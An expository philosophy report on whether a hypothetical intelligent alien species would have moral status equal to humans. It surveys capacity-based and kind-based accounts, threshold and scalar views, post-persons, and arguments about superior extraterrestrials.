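# The Moral Status of a Hypothetical Intelligent Species: Capacity, Kind, Origin and Role

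## The question and the terms it needs

Moral philosophers sometimes imagine intelligent nonhuman beings to work out what gives humans their moral importance. This report is about a species whose members reason, speak and build as humans do but have no human ancestors. Philosophers usually call such a being a "Martian". Among the creatures people actually deal with, only humans have the full powers of an adult human mind, so ordinary experience gives little help in deciding whether those powers or human ancestry matters morally. A Martian would have the powers without the ancestry, so the case is useful even though nobody has found one.

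*On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion* (Warren, 1973) describes an early version. A space traveller lands on an unknown planet, meets a race unlike anything he has seen or heard of, and has to decide whether its members are people with full moral rights or something he may use for food. Warren suggests he look for religion, art, and the making of tools, weapons or shelters. These would be good evidence that the aliens are people, but their absence would prove little, since a people might have outgrown them or never developed them. In *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?* (Arneson, 1999), the aliens look like green slime, so they have no familiar face to help us judge their status.

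We can ask what others owe the members of a hypothetical intelligent species, and what its members owe others. Answering one question does not settle the other. A newborn baby has no duties, for example, but most people think that everyone has weighty duties to it. On the first question, Persson (2012), in *The Moral Status of Extraterrestrial Life*, asks whether it matters that a life-form is intelligent or sentient (able to feel pleasure and pain), and then whether it matters that the life-form is extraterrestrial. Intelligence and sentience concern what a being can do or undergo, while being extraterrestrial concerns where it comes from.

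### Moral status

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* says this means there are moral reasons or requirements, for the being's own sake, about how others treat it. Smashing a neighbour's window is wrong because of the neighbour, not the window, but someone who torments the neighbour's dog has a reason to stop for the dog's own sake, whatever the neighbour thinks. Many writers say "moral standing" or "moral considerability" instead.

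*Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) quotes a more exact definition by the philosopher David DeGrazia. Saying that X has moral status means that moral agents have obligations regarding X, that X has interests, and that the obligations are based at least partly on those interests. On this analysis the term is shorthand, and some philosophers would rather drop it and speak directly of interests and obligations. Its defenders reply that it has a distinct function, which is to connect people's obligations towards a being with the non-moral facts about that being. The dispute over a Martian's moral status is about that connection.

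Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, think a being has moral status if its welfare counts toward that total. Other philosophers think moral status gives reasons that come before the total and may conflict with it. They usually hold that a person who ignores those reasons without justification acts wrongly and also wrongs the being.

*Full moral status* is the highest status on views that allow degrees. Most people now credit it to every adult human without severe cognitive impairment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds up to three elements in it:

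- A stringent presumption against interference. Others may not kill the being, experiment on it or directly cause it to suffer, even to save several other beings of the same status. The presumption may give way in extreme cases, perhaps when a very large number of lives are at stake, but even then there is reason for strong regret. It also excludes some considerations altogether: the pleasure that someone would get from a killing does not count in its favour even slightly.
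- A strong reason to aid the being, which more things can outweigh than can outweigh the presumption against killing it.
- A strong reason to treat the being fairly, for instance by sharing goods equally among those who would benefit equally. A farmer need not worry about fairness in dividing feed between cows and chickens.

All accounts of full moral status include the first element, fewer include the second, and fewer still the third. So a person who grants Martians full moral status has ruled out killing them for their organs, but has not necessarily granted them a fair share of a scarce medicine. Full status is also compatible with some paternalism. A seven-year-old typically has full status, and adults may still overrule the child in some matters.

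### Thresholds and scales

If moral status rests on some capacity, such as the capacity to value things, there is a further question of whether having more of it brings more status. On a *threshold conception*, every being with enough of the capacity has the same status. On a *scalar conception*, status rises with the capacity.

A small calculation shows how the threshold and scalar views differ. *Suffering and Moral Status* (McMahan, 2021) describes a device from the philosopher Shelly Kagan that treats status as a multiplier on how much a being's welfare counts. If a person's multiplier is 1 and an animal has half a person's status, suffering of −10 counts as −10 in the person and −5 in the animal. In this example, three beings have invented scores of 30, 60 and 90 for the capacity to value, and each has suffering of −10. The threshold view uses a multiplier of 1 for scores above 50 and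 one half for scores below. The scalar view divides each score by 60 to get the multiplier.

| Score for the capacity | Suffering counts as (threshold view) | Suffering counts as (scalar view) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −5 | −5 |
| 60 | −10 | −10 |
| 90 | −10 | −15 |

The two views agree about the first two beings and disagree about the third. They also differ on beings near the threshold. Beings that score 49 and 51 are nearly alike, but on the threshold view the first being's suffering counts half as much as the second's. On the scalar view their suffering counts almost equally, at about −8.2 and −8.5.

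Each conception faces an objection. Arneson compares the threshold view to a rule that tall is better than short and that everyone over six feet is a first-class citizen. If height is what matters, it is unclear why extra inches above six feet should count for nothing. The scalar view avoids this objection, but it implies that cleverer humans have a higher status than less clever ones, which hardly anyone accepts. Mixed views are also possible, on which status rises with capacity and then levels off where personhood begins. Some philosophers reject a multiplier for pain in particular. McMahan quotes Peter Singer's remark that "pain is pain", meaning that equal suffering matters equally whoever undergoes it.

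The word "full" suggests that no moral status is higher, but *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* leaves open whether beings with minds much better than ours might have a higher one. That problem does not arise for the species considered here as a whole, because it equals humanity in thought and technology. A scalar view would still rank some individuals of either species above others.

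### Having duties and being owed them

A *moral agent* is a being that can have duties and bear responsibility for keeping them. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2011) defines moral agents as the possible sources of moral action and *moral patients* as its possible receivers. Whether the two classes have the same members depends on the moral theory. Haksar explains in *Agents versus recipients* that followers of Kant hold that persons are the only agents and the only patients, so cruelty to animals is wrong only because it may indirectly harm persons. For utilitarians, every sentient being is a patient, and many patients are not agents. Haksar thinks there could be agents to whom nobody owes anything only in a weak sense of agency that includes robots and corporations.

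Doing wrong also differs from wronging someone. Thompson, in *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, distinguishes "X did wrong in doing A" from "X wronged Y by doing A". The second statement links two parties, because it implies that X had a duty *to* Y and Y had a right against X. Philosophers call such duties *directed duties*. Thompson's example of doing wrong without wronging the other person is a lie told to someone who is prying unjustly. The liar may have good cause for shame, but the person who pried does not seem to be a victim. Whether it would be wrong for a Martian to kill a human is therefore a separate question from whether the killing would wrong the human.

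### Reasons that hold for every agent

Moral status has an *impartiality condition*, meaning that the reasons that constitute it apply to every moral agent, whatever that agent's ties to the being in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "human" and "intelligent Martian" as examples of agents bound by these reasons. A father has at least two reasons not to kill his child. He shares the reason that comes from the child's moral status with every stranger, but not the one that comes from being the child's father.

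In *Our Fellow Creatures*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2005) uses Martians to apply the test. He calls reasons that potentially apply to anyone "agent-neutral" and reasons that apply only to the parties to some relation "agent-relative". Suppose humans must give special care to a severely impaired human because they belong to the same species, much as relatives must care for one another. A Martian visitor would be outside that relation, so it would have at most an indirect reason to help, out of respect for the humans who care, as people take care with other people's pets. Such a relation therefore does not give the impaired human moral status in the sense defined here.

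The condition also applies in the other direction. A treaty between humans and Martians would create duties on both sides, but a claim not to be killed that came only from the treaty would not give a Martian moral status. Nor would a policy of treating Martians well for fear of their weapons, since the reason for the policy is human safety.

A stronger reason to help one being does not show that it has a higher moral status. Suppose a rescuer can save either a human with fifty years left to live or a Martian with five hundred. The rescuer may have a stronger reason to save the Martian because it stands to lose more, even if the two have equal status.

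### Four meanings of "what a being is"

We can call an account of moral status a *capacity account* if it bases that status on what an individual can do or undergo. Rival accounts base it on what the individual is, which can mean at least four things: its biological species, its metaphysical kind, its origin or its assigned role. In an ordinary human adult, all four occur together with the usual human capacities. Four imaginary or unusual beings let us consider these features separately.

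| Being | Capacities of a human adult? | What separates it from an ordinary human adult |
|---|---|---|
| Martian | Yes | It belongs to another biological species |
| Severely impaired human | No | It lacks the capacities typical of its kind |
| Twin human | Yes | It shares no ancestors with humans |
| Being made to serve | Yes | Its maker gave it a servant's role |

A *biological species* is a group that biologists define by criteria such as interbreeding, descent or DNA. None of these is a mental capacity, so a Martian could think exactly as a human does without meeting any biological criterion for being human. Warren therefore distinguishes two senses of the word "human". In the genetic sense it means a member of the species, and in the moral sense it means a full member of the moral community.

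A *metaphysical kind* is the sort of thing an individual fundamentally is. The late Roman philosopher Boethius defined a person as an "individual substance of a rational nature". Thompson points out that this definition covers both humans and Martians, including Martian babies, who cannot yet reason. So beings of different species may belong to one kind. A *kind account* holds that moral status comes from membership of a species or other kind, whatever the individual member can do. The test case is a human whose mental capacities and potential are no greater than an animal's. Defenders of kind accounts say that this human still has a rational nature, which injury or disease has blocked. Critics doubt that anyone has a rational nature apart from the capacities themselves.

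*Origin* is harder to isolate, because a being from elsewhere will normally differ in body and mind too. Thompson removes those differences with the *twin human*, a being on a distant planet with exactly the same inner constitution as ours but no ancestors in common with us. Thompson counts twin humans as a distinct life form, and anyone who defines a species as a *lineage*, a line of descent by reproduction, will agree. Someone who goes by DNA alone might call them human. In a contrasting case from Warren, alien scientists break the traveller's body into cells and grow each cell in a laboratory into a new, genetically human adult with his genetic code, abilities and knowledge.

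An *assigned role* is a function or office that a being receives from outside itself, whether from God, a maker or a law. A being could have all the powers of a human adult and have been made to serve. Its purpose would be a fact about its maker's intentions, which could change without any change in the being's mind. Some philosophers think that such purposes matter. In environmental ethics, Andrew Brennan and Eric Katz have held that a thing nobody designed for any purpose deserves, for that reason, to be treated as an end and not merely as a means. A being made to serve would lack that ground of status, though it could have others.

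Arguments about roles are often arguments about capacities. Aristotle defended slavery by claiming that some humans are "natural slaves" who lack the capacity to deliberate or look ahead well enough to direct themselves. But many people who could deliberate and plan as well as their owners were still legally slaves.

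## The argument from equal capacities

The most direct argument for giving Martians the same moral status as humans is based on shared capacities. If Martians think, plan, value and suffer as humans do, and ancestry does not matter in itself, then nothing seems to justify ranking them lower. The idea goes back to two philosophers who distinguished being a person from being human.

John Locke distinguished a "man" from a "person" in the second edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1694). A man is a living animal with a certain kind of body, while a person is a thinking being with reason and reflection that can recognise itself as the same thinking thing at different times and places. He illustrated this with a traveller's tale about a parrot in Brazil that gave sensible answers to questions. He thought that people who believed the tale would still call the bird a rational parrot,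 not a man, and that a creature of human shape with no more reason than a parrot would still be a man. Locke wanted to explain what makes someone the same person over time, and so answerable for past acts. He did not discuss what people would owe a rational parrot, but his definition of a person mentions no species, so a Martian could meet it.

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant held that every rational being is an end in itself, so nobody may treat it merely as a means. Such a being has dignity rather than a price, because nothing equivalent could replace it. Arneson traces this dignity to a capacity for moral freedom, which is the ability to choose ends by one's own idea of what is good and to regulate that choice by one's own idea of what morality requires. Kant wrote that he had once despised uneducated people and that Rousseau had corrected him. A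 rational Martian would have the same dignity, and Kant thought that the moral law binds rational beings of every kind.

### The premises

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, state the modern version, which they call the no-relevant-difference argument. They wrote it for possible machines that reason, enjoy and suffer as humans do. With Martians in place of machines, it runs as follows:

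1. If one being deserves a certain degree of moral consideration and another does not, some relevant difference between them must account for this.
2. Martians do not differ from humans in any relevant respect.
3. So Martians deserve the same degree of moral consideration as humans.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Few people would deny premise 1, because that would mean that two beings could differ in status for no reason. Schwitzgebel and Garza turn this premise into a challenge, the "Difference Test": anyone who ranks one sort of being above another should be able to name the difference that justifies the ranking.

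Premise 2 is harder to establish. By stipulation, the Martian has the same capacities as humans, so it differs from them only in species, birthplace, ancestry and body. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that none of these differences matters directly, because only psychological and social properties do. On their view, a body matters only when it affects how a being thinks, feels or relates to others. Part of their evidence is that the well-known modern secular theories of moral status all appeal to psychological or social properties. This support is fairly weak because it leaves out the religious and Aristotelian theories most likely to conflict with their claim.

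Schwitzgebel and Garza also argue from imagined cases. In one, some members of a society were built from raw materials as infants and have no *Homo sapiens* ancestors, but neither they nor their friends know it. Schwitzgebel and Garza think it would be a cruel mistake to demote these people when the truth came out. The case is persuasive evidence that ancestry doesn't matter to moral status. It helps less with a Martian who landed yesterday, because the built people already have friends and neighbours, and Schwitzgebel and Garza allow social ties to count. They also consider a Hobbesian view that humans and aliens owe each other nothing until they make a contract. They call its extreme form odious because it would excuse torturing an intelligent alien. The impartiality condition on moral status supports them, since it means that a lack of neighbours cannot lower a Martian's status.

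McMahan's "superchimp" similarly challenges the idea that moral status depends on species. It is a chimpanzee that has acquired the mental powers of a ten-year-old child, perhaps through gene editing. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* endorses the intuition that it should also have a ten-year-old's moral status, although it is still a chimpanzee.

The argument does not require a finished theory of moral status. In a reply to the philosopher David Gunkel, Schwitzgebel (2023) points out that people can know that skin colour and a Y chromosome are not the basis of moral status without knowing what the basis is. A defender of Martians has to add that species is not the basis either, which defenders of kind accounts dispute.

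### E.T.

In *Against "Humanism"*, Cushing tests the step with E.T., the stranded alien of Steven Spielberg's 1982 film. He argues against the view that only humans could be moral persons, meaning beings with the basic rights of an ordinary adult. E.T. is rational, sentient and highly intelligent, but not human. Cushing judges that killing him would be murder, as wrong as killing an innocent adult human, and reports that the overwhelming majority of the students he asked agreed. E.T. equals or surpasses humans in everything else that might matter, so only his species could make killing him less wrong.

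Peter Singer uses the same film in *Do Aliens Have Inalienable Rights?*, a 2017 essay for the magazine Nautilus. He asks students whether scientists could permissibly kill and dissect E.T. for research that would surely be fascinating, and they unanimously say no. Singer thinks an alien makes a better example than a pig because humans have never eaten E.T.'s kind or used them as beasts of burden, and so have no habit to defend.

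These are classroom polls about a lovable film character, and affection for the character may partly explain the results. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe a Disneyland show at which Schwitzgebel found the robot ASIMO so cute that he would have hesitated to shoot it, though they assume it is no more conscious than a laptop. Arneson's green-slime aliens are a better test in this respect, and he reaches the same verdict, that humans would have to include them if they showed rational, autonomous agency.

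The two polls also support different conclusions. Singer's students agree that dissecting E.T. would be wrong, but E.T. could still have a lower status than a human, and Singer calls their answer only a first step. Cushing's students say that killing E.T. would be as bad as murder. Their answer shows that a being can have full status without being human, but it does not show that E.T. has that status because of its own capacities. A defender of a kind account can say that E.T. has it as a member of a rational kind.

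### Which capacity counts

Philosophers have proposed many capacities as the basis of full moral status. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* lists the ability to will, planning for the future, self-awareness, the capacity to care and the capacity to take part in communal relationships. A species that matches humans in all of them would have full moral status whichever one is the basis. The choice matters if the species matches humans in intellect but lacks another capacity.

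Consider a species that builds cities and debates ethics but never feels pleasure, pain or any emotion. It might still be conscious, with visual experiences and a stream of thought, or it might have no experience at all. The main candidates then give different verdicts:

| Basis of full status | Conscious, but without pleasure, pain or emotion | No experience at all |
|---|---|---|
| Sentience | No status | No status |
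| Self-awareness | Full status | Full status only if a being can be self-aware without experience |
| Autonomy | Full status | Full status only if a being can choose for reasons without experience |
| Valuing or caring | Full status only if valuing needs no emotion | Full status only if valuing needs neither emotion nor experience |

According to Singer's essay, people should avoid harming any conscious being and should help its life go well where they reasonably can. If only suffering and happiness make a life go badly or well, this principle requires people to do very little for the unfeeling species. Followers of Kant would reach the opposite conclusion, because they believe a being that sets its own ends has dignity whether or not it enjoys reaching them. Schwitzgebel and Garza's argument does not settle the matter, because it concerns machines that can feel joy and suffering. An unfeeling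 Martian lacks those feelings, and that difference from humans might well be morally relevant.

In *How to Count Animals, more or less*, Shelly Kagan (2019) says that sentience and agency (the ability to set and pursue goals) are each enough for a being to count morally, so the unfeeling species would count. But he also thinks that a being's status rises with its capacity for well-being, so this species would probably rank below one that could reason equally well and also enjoy its life.

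Aliens can also help test a proposed capacity. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that persons differ from other beings in having second-order volitions, which are desires about which of their desires should move them to act. Arneson imagines a deer that, when in heat, briefly wants its ordinary wish to graze to stop. The deer has a second-order volition but is obviously not a person. He then imagines creatures on a distant planet who reason well about what is good and almost always act on their conclusions. Their desires cause them so little trouble that they never form desires about those desires. Arneson is inclined to count these aliens as persons with full rights. He adds that intellect may not be all that matters, because people may revere humanity partly for its capacity for sympathy, friendship and love. Science fiction has many brilliant aliens with purely predatory desires, and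 what humans would owe them is less clear.

### Whether technology matters in itself

The species considered here also equals humans in technology. H. Beam Piper's novel *Little Fuzzy* (1962) is about how much technology should count. A company holds the planet Zarathustra on the understanding that it has no intelligent natives. Then a prospector finds small furry creatures there, the Fuzzies, who make simple tools, and a company scientist kills one. Whether the killing is murder depends on whether the Fuzzies are "sapient", the novel's word for having a humanlike mind. The usual rule is that anything that talks and builds a fire is sapient. The Fuzzies don't build fires and seem not to talk, but they turn out to speak at a pitch too high for humans to hear, and the court accepts them as sapient.

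The rule is a sensible guide to evidence, since building a fire takes foresight and conversation takes thought, so a being that does both very likely has a mind like ours. But it does not explain well why such beings matter. If making fire mattered in itself, a Fuzzy would gain moral status when it first lit one, and a person stranded without the means to make fire would lose hers. Human technology has changed enormously in the past ten thousand years, yet hardly anyone thinks that people now have a higher moral status than their ancestors did. A lack of technology is also poor evidence that a species lacks a mind, as Warren said of her space traveller's aliens. An intelligent species in a deep ocean might never have had the chance to make fire.

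One moral theory makes technology directly relevant. Arneson describes David Gauthier's contractarianism, which holds that moral rules are the constraints self-interested parties would rationally accept. A party that can neither threaten nor benefit the others gets little or no consideration. Starships would directly improve a Martian's position under this theory by making it worth bargaining with. But a claim that rests on bargaining power, like one that rests only on a treaty, is not moral status.

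### Infants and impaired humans

The main objection to capacity accounts is that if full status requires advanced capacities, some humans do not have it, though most people think they do. A newborn baby cannot reason, plan or take responsibility, and some people with severe cognitive impairments never will. Arneson quotes Jeremy Bentham's observation that a full-grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old infant. McMahan, in *Challenges to Human Equality*, distinguishes two problems. The "separation problem" is to find a morally significant intrinsic difference between all humans and all animals. The "equality problem" is to explain how all humans can be equals when some have psychological capacities no higher than those of certain animals.

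The objection weakens the Martian's claim less than it weakens capacity accounts in general. It suggests that advanced capacities are not *necessary* for full moral status, while the argument for Martians requires only that they be *sufficient*. Cushing draws this distinction for moral agency, holding that every moral agent is a person but that there may be persons who are not agents. Unless human babies are protected because they are biologically human, whatever protects them will also protect Martian babies.

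A capacity theorist can accept that babies lack full moral status, as Michael Tooley and some other philosophers have. Cushing points out that if babies have no rights, researchers could in principle test drugs on them, and the results would be more useful than those from animals. Thalidomide, for example, did no harm in animal tests but had disastrous effects on human fetuses. Most people find such experiments on babies appalling.

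Another option appeals to potential, since a healthy baby will one day reason. Cushing replies that a potential voter does not have the rights of a voter. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* also objects that an egg and a sperm together have the potential to become an adult. Some impaired humans lack the potential to reason, but Kagan suggests that a being's status rises somewhat if it *could have had* a higher one under different conditions in the past. A woman whose brain injury at birth left her unable to reason could have been a person in Kagan's sense, and this counts in her favour now. Kagan accepts that her status would still be lower than an actual person's.

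A different proposal is that moral agents confer full status on babies and impaired humans, much as a country naturalises immigrants. Cushing objects that this leaves the weakest humans dependent on other people's preferences. A voter who disliked children and loved her cat could propose admitting the cat and excluding the babies, and nobody could object that she had wronged the babies.

The remaining option is to lower the requirement. If sentience is enough for full status, then babies, nearly all impaired humans and a great many animals have full status. Granting it to those animals would rule out much of farming and animal research. Cushing and Singer both welcome this result, but most people do not. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* questions whether any current unified theory can give babies and impaired humans full status, give animals less, and avoid favouring humans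 as such. Accounts based on kind try to do this by appealing to the nature a baby shares with reasoning adults.

### Whether a more capable species would outrank humans

If better reasoning puts humans above sheep, a species that reasons much better than humans might stand above humans. The underlying difficulty, which Arneson calls the "Singer Problem", is to find a principle that ranks humans above animals because of their mental capacities, yet ranks all humans equally even though their mental capacities differ.

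The usual solution is to set a threshold. The philosopher John Rawls based equality on a *range property*, which *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality* (Floris 2023) defines as the all-or-nothing property of having a variable feature within a certain range. Every point inside a circle is equally inside it, however near the edge. Likewise, everyone with enough of a sense of justice would be equally a person, so a very intelligent Martian would be no more a person than a much less intelligent human.

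Arneson's complaint about height applies to this proposal too. The gap in rational capacity between barely qualifying persons and "saintly geniuses" may be as large as the gap between persons and beings who just miss personhood, yet the first gap makes no difference to status. A follower of Kant might answer that the capacity to set ends does not come in degrees. Arneson replies by imagining a being that makes only three decisions in its life, one per decade, and each time decides to have lunch. It can set ends, but nobody would call it a person. The relevant capacity seems to be setting sensible ends at a reasonable pace in light of complicated considerations, and some beings do that better than others.

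*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* goes further, concluding that nobody can consistently believe both that all persons are equal and that persons rank far above animals. It argues that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so crossing one can make only a moderate difference to status, and large differences must depend mainly on how far beings are from the threshold. On this view, humans who claimed equality with a much cleverer species would have to stop claiming great superiority over chimpanzees.

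Kagan instead accepts a hierarchy in which status, in principle, rises with capacity. But he thinks moral rules must suit the limited knowledge and motivation of those who follow them. People could not work with a separate status for every individual, so there should be only a few levels, perhaps five or six, with all normal human adults on the same one. A human genius would therefore not outrank her neighbours, though a vastly superior species could outrank humanity. Kagan finds that acceptable and adds that the superior beings would still have strong duties to humans.

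In his review of *How to Count Animals, more or less*, Jeff Sebo argues that the intuitions behind the hierarchy are unreliable, because people underestimate animals' minds and benefit from ranking them low. He rejects the hierarchy and prefers the view that every being with moral status has it equally. *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* (Douglas 2012) discusses a similar view, David DeGrazia's "Interests Model", which holds that all sentient beings have the same status but some are owed more because they have more or stronger interests.

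Equal status of this kind might not help humans much in a conflict with a more capable species. Schwitzgebel and Garza adapt an example of Robert Nozick's in which a being gets a hundred times as much pleasure from each cookie as a human does. A simple utilitarian would give that being all the cookies, although its status is no higher than ours.

### The dispute over post-persons

Much of the debate about higher status concerns "post-persons", hypothetical beings who would stand above persons as persons stand above animals. The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that such beings are possible. He defines a person as a being that can reason about what to do, hold others accountable and be held accountable by them. In his view, a being that already has this capacity would reason better if it had more of it, but its status would not change.

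Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, answers that a threshold can be strong or weak. No improvement above a strong threshold affects moral status. Moderate improvements above a weak one make no difference, but very large ones may. Agar gives the example of a language school that sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Students in the intermediate class differ in ability, and there is still a class above them. All humans who count as persons might similarly belong to one class, with a far more capable species in the next, so the equality of human persons is not evidence that nothing has a higher status.

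Buchanan also asks what a higher status could add if persons are already inviolable. Agar borrows a reply from McMahan, who thinks inviolability comes in degrees. Suppose saving some number of persons would justify killing one innocent person. If it were still wrong to kill a post-person to save that many persons, the post-person would be more inviolable than a person.

Nobody seems able to describe a capacity that would raise a being's moral status above that of persons. Agar thinks we should expect this, because anyone who understood a higher form of practical reasoning could perform it, at least clumsily, and would already have the higher status. Agar argues for a higher status by induction. Rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and persons have more. Since we already know of these three levels, and practical reasoning has no upper limit, a fourth level probably exists above us.

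The induction is weaker than Agar suggests. Rocks do not matter for their own sake, so the evidence consists of only two levels of moral status and the step between them. That step may also reflect a new ability, such as accountability, and not just more of an old one. Nothing in the series shows that another new ability lies further up. Agar gives good reasons to think that a higher status is possible, but not that it is likely. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* argues on different grounds that accounts based on respect for persons, like Buchanan's, imply a higher status for radically enhanced persons.

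Agar thinks it would be wrong to create post-persons, because ordinary humans would lose some of their protection. Humans experiment on rhesus monkeys for the sake of human medicine, and post-persons might be entitled to do the same to humans. Whether they would be depends on why it is wrong to sacrifice one person for another's benefit. If it is wrong because persons can reason about what to do, humans would keep their protection, since they would reason as well as before. Agar favours the view that persons are protected because they have the highest status of anyone involved. A capacity theorist has some reason to resist this view, because it implies that humans could lose protection if beings of higher status evolved on another planet, even if what humans can do or undergo stayed the same.

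Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, finds a flaw in the comparison with monkeys. Humans often mistreat monkeys, while Agar assumes that post-persons would treat humans exactly as morality requires. Morality might require post-persons to compensate humans for any harm. Even without compensation, Douglas argues, the value of post-persons' lives could outweigh the harm. He imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add persons to a world that contains only animals. The animals would be worse off, but it is not clear that adding persons would be wrong.

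*Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* reports that the philosopher Ingmar Persson accuses Agar of bias towards ordinary humans, arguing that post-persons would sacrifice humans only when morality allowed it. Agar replies that justice puts the worst off first, and that humans would be the worst off in a society of humans and post-persons.

### Morally superior extraterrestrials

The bioethicist Vojin Rakić takes the opposite side from Agar in a paper titled *We Must Create Beings with Moral Standing Superior to Our Own*. One of the arguments on this side is that morally better beings would be less likely to cause "ultimate harm", a catastrophe that wipes out humanity or permanently limits its potential. Ćirković and Katić (2022), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence and moral standing*, suggest that evolution may already have produced such beings elsewhere. They conclude that people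 should support SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Their argument has four premises:

1. It is morally laudable to seek moral education.
2. If morally superior post-persons are possible, they could educate us by communicating with us.
3. Some share of these post-persons, greater than zero, are extraterrestrial.
4. SETI is the way to communicate with them.

Premise 3 requires such beings to exist, because we can't learn from beings that are merely possible. Ćirković and Katić argue that if such beings are possible, evolution will produce them somewhere in so large a universe. In a footnote, they concede that such beings might be possible but not have emerged yet, though they think this unlikely. Premise 4 holds if SETI covers every scientific method of making contact, but a signal with no prospect of conversation might teach us very little about ethics.

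Ćirković and Katić argue from the ages of planets that superior beings are likely. The median Earth-like planet is about two billion years older than Earth, so other intelligent species have probably had longer both to develop and to destroy themselves. If moral improvement is the best protection against self-destruction, most of the old species that remain will have improved morally.

Few dangerous species would survive for long by luck alone. If a civilisation runs a 1% risk of destroying itself every century, its chance of lasting 100,000 years is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000. So Ćirković and Katić are right that very old civilisations must usually have reduced their risks. But these civilisations might have done so without becoming morally better, for example by strict surveillance, by spreading over many planets, or by living under one government that crushed every rival.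 Survival also depends mainly on how a species treats its own members, so a species that was scrupulously fair to them but regarded all outsiders as livestock could last just as long.

Being morally better is also different from having a higher moral status. Ćirković and Katić define post-persons as beings who reason well about morality and always act on it, and they treat this as sufficient for superior status. Agar distinguishes improving someone's moral dispositions, which makes their character or actions better, from raising their status, which increases what others owe them. Arneson similarly separates the worth people earn by their conduct from the worth they have simply as persons. A saint deserves more admiration than a petty thief, but killing the thief for his organs is no less wrong than killing the saint for hers. A species of saints could therefore be excellent teachers of ethics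 without having a higher moral status than those they teach.

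## Belonging to an intelligent kind

Kind accounts are meant to explain why babies and severely impaired humans have full moral status, which is difficult to explain with capacity accounts. Defenders of kind accounts disagree about which kind matters, so they also disagree about the moral status of Martians.

The most restrictive version is the *humans-only view*, that a being has full moral status if and only if it belongs to the human species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this view to the philosopher Stanley Benn, writing in 1967. The *two-route view* gives full moral status to humans and to any other being with advanced mental capacities. The *intelligent-species view* gives it to every member of any species whose normal members have such capacities.

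The table applies these views to a healthy Martian and to a severely impaired one, whose mental capacities and potential are no greater than an animal's. For comparison, the last row shows a capacity account that requires advanced capacities.

| View | Healthy Martian | Severely impaired Martian | Severely impaired human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans-only | Less than full | Less than full | Full |
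| Two-route | Full | Less than full | Full |
| Intelligent-species | Full | Full | Full |
| Capacity account | Full | Less than full | Less than full |

*The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering* describes a lecture in which Kagan discussed Superman. Like E.T., Superman is a counterexample to the humans-only view because nobody thinks he matters less for belonging to another species.

On the two-route view, a being has full moral status if it has advanced capacities or is human. Superman qualifies by his capacities, but the two routes have little to do with each other, since one is psychological and the other biological. The view also ranks an impaired human above an impaired Martian, even if both have the same limited abilities and belong to species whose healthy members can reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this unacceptably arbitrary.

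The intelligent-species view gives equal moral status to all members of an intelligent species, including those who lack the capacities typical of it. Carl Cohen, who defended experiments on animals, wrote in 1986 that people do not leave the moral community when a disability stops them from functioning as moral agents, because "the issue is one of kind". John Finnis holds that a person is a being of a kind with a rational nature. T. M. Scanlon holds that we can wrong any being whose kind is normally capable of "judgment-sensitive attitudes", such as beliefs and intentions that respond to reasons. Scanlon fits this group less clearly, because he also appeals to the special relation between humans and anyone of human birth.

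In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan calls this line of thought the "nature-of-the-kind argument". If it succeeded, it would meet the impartiality condition on moral status. Martians would have to treat a severely impaired human with the same respect as any other human, and humans would owe the same to an impaired Martian.

### Rational nature

Peter Singer points out in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016) that appeals to what is typical of a species are common in natural law ethics, which bases morality on human nature. Writers in this tradition often use "kind" to mean more than a biological species, and many start from Boethius's definition of a person.

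Boethius defined a person as an "individual substance of a rational nature" when writing about a theological dispute over whether Christ was one person or two. A substance exists in its own right, as a horse does but its colour does not. A substance's nature makes it the sort of thing it is. Boethius counted God and angels as persons along with humans, so he did not intend his definition to cover only one species.

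The contemporary philosophers Patrick Lee and Robert P. George use a similar idea to defend the equal dignity of all humans. They distinguish a basic capacity for reasoning and free choice, which a being has because of its nature, from the ability to exercise that capacity now. A sleeping adult can exercise it on waking, a baby needs years of growth first, and a severely impaired adult may never be able to exercise it because of injury or disease. On Lee and George's view, all three have the basic capacity and therefore the same dignity. The view also avoids ranking people by intelligence, since a being either has a rational nature or lacks one.

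Rational aliens qualify on the same terms as humans, because a rational nature does not require human ancestors or a human body. If healthy adult Martians can reason because of the kind of being they are, then impaired Martians share that nature and have the same dignity.

This version has an advantage over the intelligent-species view because a nature belongs to each individual that has it, while what is normal for a species is a fact about a population. McMahan believes that only an individual's intrinsic properties, which do not depend on its relations to others, can give it moral status. A rational nature would be such a property, provided that impaired humans and Martians really have one.

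### Whether every rational animal is human

Most philosophers have agreed with Locke that there could be rational animals of other species, such as the parrot he discusses. But Oderberg (2014) argues in *Could There Be A Superhuman Species?* that any rational animal would be human in the metaphysical sense, whatever biologists called it.

Oderberg classifies organisms by their appearance, structure and characteristic functions. In his view, genes matter to classification only because of what they do, and ancestry doesn't matter at all. He accepts Aristotle's definition of a human being as a rational animal. All rational animals can think in abstract concepts, which he argues gives them language and makes things like life plans, humour and morality possible. As animals, they also all feed, reproduce and sense their surroundings in some way. Oderberg concludes that they are alike in what matters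 most to how they live, and so belong to one species.

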